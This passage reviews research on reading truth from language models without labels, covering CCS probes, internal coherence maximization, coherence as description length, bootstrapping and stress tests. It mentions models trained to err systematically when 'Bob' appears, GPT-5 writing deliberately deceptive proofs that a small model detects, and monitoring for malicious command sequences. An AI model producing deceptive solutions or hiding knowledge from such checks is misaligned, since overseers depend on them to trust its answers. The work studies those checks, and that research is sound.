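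They also found that the distractions had less effect than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. Alice's stated opinion reduced most of the Mistral probes to chance accuracy, but only a few of them matched her opinion. In the experiment about companies, CCS found the right topics in all three models tested, with or without the repair.

Clustering did not make the probes less sensitive to instructions. On a set of true and false claims, CCS was 66% accurate with a plain prompt and 76% accurate when the prompt described a careful professor. With clustering, it was 65% and 76% accurate. Laurito and colleagues say that their method does not distinguish a model's knowledge from simulated knowledge.

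#### Adding conditions

EleutherAI added a reward for giving paraphrases the same score, and an optional term that uses labels. They tested this on Mallen and colleagues' models, which make systematic mistakes only when the prompt mentions "Bob". They measured the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. Averaged over all layers, the best versions scored 0.648. A simple probe with labels scored 0.63, and PCA with an equal weight on consistency scored 0.611.

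EleutherAI called the experimental side of the project largely unsuccessful. Paraphrases helped slightly at most, and requiring a statement and its negation to get opposite scores made the results worse across all layers. Preferring directions along which the activations vary a lot did help, although EleutherAI had expected this to be useless because it had no principled justification. The test may have been unfair to these methods, since the probes read activations at a point in the text where Mallen and colleagues had not trained the models. But Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) did not find a reliable label-free technique either in their later stress tests, reported in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*.

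#### What the confidence term really does

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) suggest why variance matters. They trained probes on Llama-2-7b with only one of the two loss terms at a time, using five datasets on which CCS normally does well. Average accuracy was between 60% and 70% with the consistency loss alone, and between 81% and 100% with the confidence loss alone.

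The confidence loss prevents the answer of 0.5, and it also pushes the probe away from directions in which the activations barely vary and towards those with high variance. Along a low-variance direction, every statement gets an output close to 0.5, so the two probabilities add up to nearly one just because both are close to 0.5. Schouten and Bloem tried to block the degenerate solution in other ways, by fixing the length of θ and removing directions in which the training data did not vary at all, but this didn't restore the accuracy without the confidence loss.

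They conclude that the two scores should cancel *relative to* how much the scores vary. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the scores of the two statements along some direction of fixed length. One of their methods amounts to finding the direction with the lowest value of

sum over all questions of s⁺ × s⁻

Scores of 2 and −2 contribute −4 to this sum, while scores of 0.01 and −0.01 contribute almost nothing. Linear algebra gives the best direction exactly, so the result no longer depends on a random starting point. It also gives the next-best directions, with a number for how well each one does. If one direction does much better than the rest, the dataset probably isolates a single feature. If several do about equally well, the probe has more than one candidate.

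Two directions stand out in the model's activations on COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects. Each question gives an event and asks which of two sentences is the more likely cause or effect. The top-ranked direction classified the answers no better than guessing. When Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the most extreme scores, they found that it separated unpleasant sentences from pleasant ones. After "A man cut in front of me in the long line", for instance, it put "I confronted him" on one side and "I smiled at him" on the other. The second direction gave the right answer 70% of the time. Schouten and Bloem could identify the two candidates without labels, but they needed COPA's labels to tell which one tracked the right answers.

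## Searching for labels that fit together

CCS reads answers out of a model's activations without changing the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduced *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), which uses the model's predictions instead. ICM labels every example in a dataset "true" or "false" and searches for the set of labels that fit together best according to those predictions. Developers can then train the model on these labels as if they were real. This is a form of *unsupervised elicitation*, which means getting a model to apply its existing knowledge to a task without external labels.

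### The score

The paper illustrates its method with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

(Unit tests are short programs that check whether other code works.) The first two statements contradict each other, and so do the last two. ICM gives each possible set of labels D the score

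U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P measures how well each label can be predicted from the rest, which the paper calls mutual predictability. For each example, ICM gives a pretrained model (one that has only learned to continue text) all the other examples with their labels, and computes the probability of the remaining label. P is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, so it is never above zero, and it gets closer to zero as the labels become easier to predict. I is the number of contradictions, and α is the weight of P.

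Labelling statements 2 and 4 "true" gives a high score. Given that a person rated honesty as more harmless than lying, a model can predict how the same person would rate correct code and hacked tests. The opposite labelling contains no contradictions either, but it conflicts with the meaning of "harmless" that the model has learned, so the model predicts those labels less well. The CCS loss provided no such way to determine which side of a probe meant "true".

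### The search

A dataset of 2,000 examples has 2^2,000 possible labellings, or about 10^602, so ICM can't score them all. It builds up a good one step by step:

1. Give eight randomly chosen examples random labels, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, preferably one that could contradict an example with a label. It may also be an example that already has a label, which allows the search to correct earlier mistakes.
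3. Give it the label that the model considers most probable in view of the others.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent combination of labels for the two examples involved and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the new set of labels if its score is higher. If the score has fallen by some amount d, keep the new set anyway with probability e^(−d/T), and otherwise go back to the old one.

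T is a "temperature" that starts at 10 and falls during the search. With the paper's settings, a set that scores 2 lower than the current one has an 82% chance of being accepted at the start and about an 18% chance after 2,000 steps. Early on, the search can therefore leave a poor set of labels even if it must first accept slightly worse ones.

In a test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy fell only moderately when the researchers made all the starting labels wrong. Starting with random labels for the whole dataset was worse, because the search often got stuck.

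### One label for everything

Identical labels are the easiest to predict. If every example in the prompt is labelled "true", the model will predict "true" for the next one, whatever the statement. The table compares three ways of labelling the four statements, using made-up probabilities and the paper's usual starting value of α = 50.

| Labelled "true" | Probability of each label given the rest | α × P | I | U |
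|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements 2 and 4 | 0.9 | −21 | 0 | −21 |
| Statements 1 and 3 | 0.6 | −102 | 0 | −102 |
| All four | 0.99 | −2 | 4 | −6 |

(The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order, so two pairs make I = 4.)

Labelling everything "true" gets the highest score here, even with the penalty for contradictions. The penalty would prevent this only if α were below about 10. The paper reports that maximising the score alone leaves many contradictions, which is why the search repairs them directly. As soon as statements 1 and 2 are both labelled "true", step 4 changes one of them, so the labels can't all stay "true".

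Without a consistency rule, the search almost always ended by giving every example the same label on Alpaca, a dataset of paired chatbot answers, but it rarely did so on TruthfulQA.

In the mathematics task, the rule forbids labelling two different answers to the same problem as "true". A search that labels every solution "false" never breaks this rule, and its labels are perfectly predictable. The reported accuracy shows that ICM did not do this. The developers could prevent this by requiring at least one "true" for each problem, but that would force a mistake whenever all the solutions were wrong.

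### The longer answer is better

Labels can also vary from example to example, follow the rule everywhere and still be unrelated to the right answers. For example, if the task is to decide which of two answers is more helpful, the labels might always favour the longer one.

| Question | Answer A | Answer B | More helpful | Longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra. | Sydney, the country's largest city and its main port. | A | B |
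| How do I boil an egg? | Boil it for eight minutes, then cool it under the tap. | In water. | A | A |
| Is ice lighter than water? | Yes, which is why it floats. | No, because solids are always denser than liquids. | A | B |

If "B is better than A" is labelled true because B is longer, then "A is better than B" is labelled false for the same reason. The labels never contradict each other, so I is zero and there is nothing for step 4 to repair. They are also easy to predict, since a model can learn the pattern from a few dozen examples. As with the conditions in CCS, any property that picks one answer from each pair satisfies the consistency rule.

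Only mutual predictability can then separate length from helpfulness, and it is higher for whichever labels the model predicts more confidently. If the model gives each length label a probability of 0.95 and each helpfulness label 0.8, the length labels score higher. This is quite possible, because helpfulness is vaguer than length. The wording of the task provides some protection, because each prompt includes the question of which answer is more helpful, and the model understands the question. Whether this is enough depends on how strongly the wording affects the model's predictions compared with the pattern in the labels.

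If the longer answer happens to be more helpful in 70% of pairs, these labels are 70% accurate. That is well above chance, so it would be easy to mistake the result for a success.

### Results

The researchers tested ICM on three benchmarks, using Llama 3.1 models that had received no training after pretraining. The models judged proposed solutions to school mathematics problems on GSM8K, judged answers to questions on TruthfulQA, and chose the more helpful and harmless of two responses on Alpaca. The training sets had between 2,000 and 2,600 examples. In a fourth task, the models saw pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and chose which was more likely to be the man's.

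The table shows accuracy after training on labels from different sources. For Alpaca, the supplied labels came from one crowdworker per example, and for the other tasks they were the correct answers.

| Task | Supplied labels | ICM | Labels from GPT-4o | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
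| Author's gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% | – |

Five human annotators identified the male author only 60% of the time, so the model had an ability that people could not have taught it. Researchers want label-free methods for cases like this, but here the blog authors had stated their gender, so researchers could still check the model's answers.

The Alpaca result is harder to interpret. The test labels were majority votes of four people, so the 68% score measures agreement with a small panel. This is higher than the score from training on individual opinions, but labels based on a feature that only correlates with helpfulness, such as length, could score about as well.

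ICM's labels contain mistakes, so the researchers checked whether the models were simply insensitive to mistakes. They took the correct labels and changed some at random until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's. Models prompted with ICM's labels did substantially better than models prompted with these, probably because ICM's errors, unlike random ones, follow the model's own idea of the task.

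#### An assistant trained without human labels

The largest experiment used Claude 4 Sonnet. The researchers labelled 5,000 comparisons between two outputs with a faster version of ICM and used them to train a *reward model*, which scores how good an output is. They then trained one assistant to earn high scores from this reward model, and another to earn high scores from a reward model trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels.

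A third reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, gave both assistants about the same average score. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety, and lower on mathematics and code. "As good as" therefore means as good by another model's scores, and that model may share preferences with both.

The human labels made a clearer difference when the reward models themselves were tested. On two difficult test sets, one for chat and one for mathematics, most of the reward models were close to guessing, but the Claude 4 Sonnet model with 5,000 human labels was 66% accurate. Human labels could teach the model new distinctions, whereas ICM can only bring out those it already makes.

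#### Poems about the sun

The researchers also built a task that ICM should fail. They generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and counted that poem as better. The model was told only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing.

"The poem with the sun is better" contains no contradictions, and a model could learn to predict it from examples, so it should score reasonably well under U(D). But the search is unlikely to find it, because it starts from eight random labels and moves towards distinctions that the model already associates with good poetry. The search would be just as unlikely to find a true answer that the model doesn't associate with the question.

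### Coherence as description length

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) shows that ICM is closely related to the bit counts of Christiano and Hubinger. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability under the pretrained model. By a standard result in information theory, a set with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to describe, so the most coherent set is the one with the shortest description, with the model serving as the simplicity prior.

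In their example, somebody says which sauce they put on burgers and which on chips. Mayonnaise on both has a probability of 0.3. Four other combinations, such as mustard on burgers and ketchup on chips, have 0.175 each. For burgers alone, mustard is more likely than mayonnaise, at 0.35, and for chips alone, ketchup is more likely. But mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair, because it takes 1.74 bits, compared with 2.51 for mustard and ketchup. The most coherent pair can therefore differ from the answers that look best one at a time, which is how coherence might correct a model's individual mistakes.

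ICM's measure, mutual predictability, differs from coherence in that it predicts each answer from all the others, not just the earlier ones. Suppose the two claims of a conspiracy theory always occur together, and the model gives the pair a probability of 0.01. Each claim predicts the other with certainty, so the pair gets a perfect mutual predictability score, the same as mayonnaise on both. Under coherence, describing the pair takes 6.6 bits, because the first claim has to be predicted without the second. Qiu and colleagues expect the two measures to agree approximately in large datasets, where a few more examples hardly change a prediction.

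#### When the shortest description is true

Under this account, the same-label solution can still have a shorter description than the correct labels, so ICM still needs its consistency rule. Suppose that after n labels that are all "true", the model gives the next "true" a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2). A thousand such labels then take about 10 bits to describe, while a thousand correct labels that the model predicts with 90% confidence take 152.

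Qiu and colleagues answer the worry about conspiracy theories by arguing that such theories get long descriptions, because the model's pretraining data contains a great deal that contradicts them. But a false theory can still get the shorter description if the dataset is large enough. Suppose a false theory takes 20 bits to introduce and then predicts each label with 95% confidence, while the truth takes 1 bit to introduce and predicts each label with 85% confidence. The truth has the shorter description for the first 118 labels, and after that the false theory does. Reality is often less regular than a theory about it, so such cases may not be rare.

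They also prove a guarantee. Suppose a learner has N correctly labelled examples and balances accuracy on them against description length. If the right answers take L bits to describe, then with probability 1 − δ

accuracy ≥ 1 − √((4L + 2.9 + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N)

With L = 100, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 labelled examples, accuracy is at least 80%. With 400 labelled examples, the formula gives a number below zero, so it guarantees nothing. ICM has no labelled examples. Qiu and colleagues argue that the pretraining data take their place, but they present this as a conjecture with a heuristic argument. They also say that their optimality result concerns a worst-case lower bound and that they have not compared coherence with other kinds of regularisation.

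Their condition for success is that the right answers have a shorter description than the average set drawn from the model. This is too weak to guarantee that the search finds the truth. A guarantee would require the right answers to have a shorter description than every other set the search can reach. Suppose the model gives one false set of answers a probability of 0.4, the true set 0.3, and six other sets 0.05 each. Describing the true set takes 1.74 bits, below the average of 2.35, so the condition holds. But the search still chooses the false set, which takes only 1.32 bits.

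#### What happens in practice

In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to difficult mathematics problems and deliberately wrong but convincing ones. Qiu and colleagues had a tiny model with 0.6 billion parameters score them. When it scored each solution separately, it rated the deceptive ones as more probable. But honest solutions to related problems made each other more predictable than deceptive solutions made each other. This difference let the small model detect deception in mathematics it presumably couldn't follow.

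The researchers suggest that being plausible across many related contexts at once amounts to being truthful. That goes too far, since a simulated character's false beliefs can be as consistent as true ones. The researchers acknowledge that their deceptive solutions were artificial and that a model trained to deceive might be harder to catch.

In a second experiment, a small Llama model repeatedly answered 100 GSM8K problems, each time shown some of its other answers. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. Accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 45.9%. That round usually came about halfway through, but finding it requires an answer key. Some runs collapsed without an extra step that kept drawing on the model's original predictions.

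The third experiment ran the procedure for 2,048 rounds on twelve science questions and four emotional ones, such as a message from somebody who had just lost their job. The science answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones. Asked how photosynthesis works, Claude 3.5 Haiku ended up describing "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues had chosen a set-up that showed the effect especially clearly, and they measured style, not correctness. Still, answers that share a style are easier to predict from each other, so the search favours a shared style whether or not it suits the questions.

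*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* extends mutual predictability to free-text answers and finds that models with more predictable answers tend to have higher ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The correlation was strongest when a pretrained model did the predicting and weakest with a chat model. However, the votes measure which answers people prefer, which can differ from which are accurate. Training models on one measure of truth-seeking, such as consistency, rarely improved them on the others, and none of this training made their forecasts more accurate.

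### Simpler methods do nearly as well

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues took ICM apart to see which of its ingredients mattered. They measured how much of the distance between the untrained model and a model with correct labels each method covers:

share recovered = (method − untrained) / (correct labels − untrained)

On GSM8K, for example, the untrained model was right about 51% of the time. Adding four examples with random labels to the prompt raised its accuracy to 61%, compared with 68% when the labels were correct. Random labels therefore gave about 59% of the improvement that correct labels did.

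Random labels contain no information about which solutions are right, but they do show the model what the questions look like and that it should answer "true" or "false". Across the datasets, they recovered 53–93% of the gap, so a good part of ICM's advantage over an untrained model may have little to do with coherence. The original prompts also ended with a stray space, which made the untrained models look worse than they were because Llama models tend to predict numbers instead of words after such a space.

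*Bootstrapping* uses the model's predictions from one round as examples in the next, and the consistency rule corrects those predictions, for instance by accepting only the most confident of several conflicting answers. The two methods together recovered 83–100% of the gap with prompting and 91–99% with training, without calculating mutual predictability. Bootstrapping probably increases mutual predictability indirectly, because the model sees existing labels when it chooses each new one.

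The simple methods fell behind on larger datasets. With about 30,000 examples instead of 2,000, training on correct labels gained roughly another 10 percentage points of accuracy, while most of the label-free methods gained nothing and some fell to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at this size.

They had trouble with ICM even on small datasets. With the official code and the original settings, the accuracy of its labels on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. On the gender task, accuracy peaked at about 65% and drifted down to 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems. Stopping at the peak would again have required labels. ICM is also slow, because every step recalculates the prediction for every labelled example. Labelling 256 examples took hours on four powerful processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000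 in about 40 minutes.

#### Labels inside the consistency rule

Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the TruthfulQA experiment used labels. Its consistency rule required two answers to the same question to get the same label if both were right or both were wrong, and opposite labels otherwise, so the program had to consult the answer key to apply it.

Under the rule, one correct label is enough to determine the labels of all the answers to a question. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its country's government. The proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, and the answer key gives all four the same label. A model that isn't sure about Saint Petersburg but knows that London hosts the British government can label London "false", and the rule then makes the other three "false" too.

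This weakens the most interesting benchmark result, ICM's 90.9% on TruthfulQA, because some of that accuracy may have come from the answer key. TruthfulQA tests popular misconceptions, so the result had looked like good evidence that ICM finds the truth even where many people believe something else. The GSM8K and Alpaca rules don't have this problem, because one can apply them without knowing which answer is right.

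### Three harder kinds of data

The usual benchmarks are also easier than real tasks because truth is often the most noticeable difference between the examples, about half of the examples are true, and every question has an answer. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues built datasets that each lack one of these properties in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026).

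They tested prompting with random labels, bootstrapping, CCS and PCA, along with probes trained on an easy task with known answers, such as deciding which of two numbers is larger. They used bootstrapping instead of ICM because it had produced labels of similar accuracy with much less compute. All the experiments used Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters.

#### Features that stand out more than truth

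The first dataset pairs a right and a wrong solution to each GSM8K problem. In one version, the researchers added to the prompt that a professor gave a certain answer, picked at random from the two solutions. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their usual accuracy when the researchers instead changed the punctuation of a random solution, and within 2 points when they changed its tense. Clustering the activations before normalising them, as Laurito and colleagues had proposed, did not noticeably reduce the professor's effect on CCS or PCA.

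The professor is a somewhat unfair distraction, because professors are usually right about school mathematics and a single prompt contains no sign that this one is guessing. The next two datasets avoid this problem by using features that were already in the data.

LIAR contains political statements from a fact-checking site. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched political leaning better than factual accuracy, as intended. Nearly every method's answers still did so when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct. This may be partly because a small model lacks the information to judge whether many of these statements are true, while their political leaning is often clear from the wording.

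That explanation doesn't work for Civil Comments, a collection of comments from a news site, because both features are visible in the text. When the question was whether a comment was sexually explicit, every label-free or easy-task method except bootstrapping gave answers that matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better. This is the longer-answer problem in real data, and the wording of the question did not prevent it.

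#### Mostly safe examples

Someone looking for malicious code will mostly find harmless code. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten commands, and some sequences secretly downloaded and ran malware. They trained the methods on sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe, then measured how often each method ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure.

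When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75. Methods struggled even with balanced data, which Canavan and colleagues attribute in their summary partly to features like answer length. Safe and malicious sequences were about equally long, so relying on length could only mislead a method. However, methods may have gained some of their score by recognising a weaker model's style, because that model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones.

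A method designed to avoid giving everything the same label can go wrong on unbalanced data. If every script in a collection is safe, the method has to mislabel some of them. The bootstrapping procedure of Shrivastava and colleagues fills its prompts with equal numbers of "true" and "false" predictions. If only one of 100 scripts is malicious, a prompt with 16 examples labelled "malicious" must contain at least 15 mistakes.

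Imbalance did not always hurt performance. On GSM8K, CCS and PCA did much worse when all the training solutions were correct, but as well as usual or better when all of them were wrong. This is surprising because normalisation should remove the information about truth in both cases, and Canavan and colleagues do not explain it.

#### Questions without an answer

The third kind of dataset mixes GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental. A good method would give the right solutions high scores, the wrong ones low scores, and the opinions something in between. Canavan and colleagues measure this with

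relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(all)

Var(G) is the variance of the scores for mathematics, and Var(all) is the variance when half the scores come from mathematics and half from politics. The result is 100% if every political opinion gets the average mathematics score, and 50% if the two sets of scores look the same.

No label-free or easy-task method reached 60%, although some scored above 0.8 at ranking the GSM8K solutions. If the two averages are equal, 60% means that scores vary two-thirds as much for opinions as for mathematics. CCS had mostly learned to tell mathematics from politics. Canavan and colleagues report that bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. This labelling is very coherent, but it assigns truth values to statements that have none.

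### Ensembles and easy labels

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. An *ensemble* combines many probes in the hope that some track the truth even if the most noticeable feature is something else. They used 128 or 256 probes, either random or taken from successive PCA directions.

One way to combine the probes is by consensus. The procedure adds them one at a time and reverses any probe that disagrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples, which keeps the probes from cancelling each other out. It needs no labels, but the ensemble follows the majority of the probes, so if most of them respond to political leaning, the ensemble will too.

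The other remedy uses labels from the easy task. In one version, the researchers train a single probe on the CCS loss for the hard task and on correct answers for the easy one. In another, they weight each probe in an ensemble by how well it ranks the easy answers. With their formula, a probe that scores 0.9 on the easy task gets about 20 times the weight of one that scores 0.6. A probe that detects toxicity should be useless for comparing numbers, so it should get little weight.

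Both remedies helped in some cases. Ensembles of PCA probes were the only methods whose answers on LIAR followed factual correctness more than political leaning, but their answers on Civil Comments still followed toxicity. On the mixture of mathematics and politics, a PCA ensemble weighted by the easy task did poorly even at ranking the mathematics solutions.

Supervised training on easy labels alone gave the best result on malicious commands. A probe trained only to compare numbers scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model, and the share of safe examples could not affect the probe because it was not trained on them. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.67, below the 0.75 that CCS achieved on balanced data.
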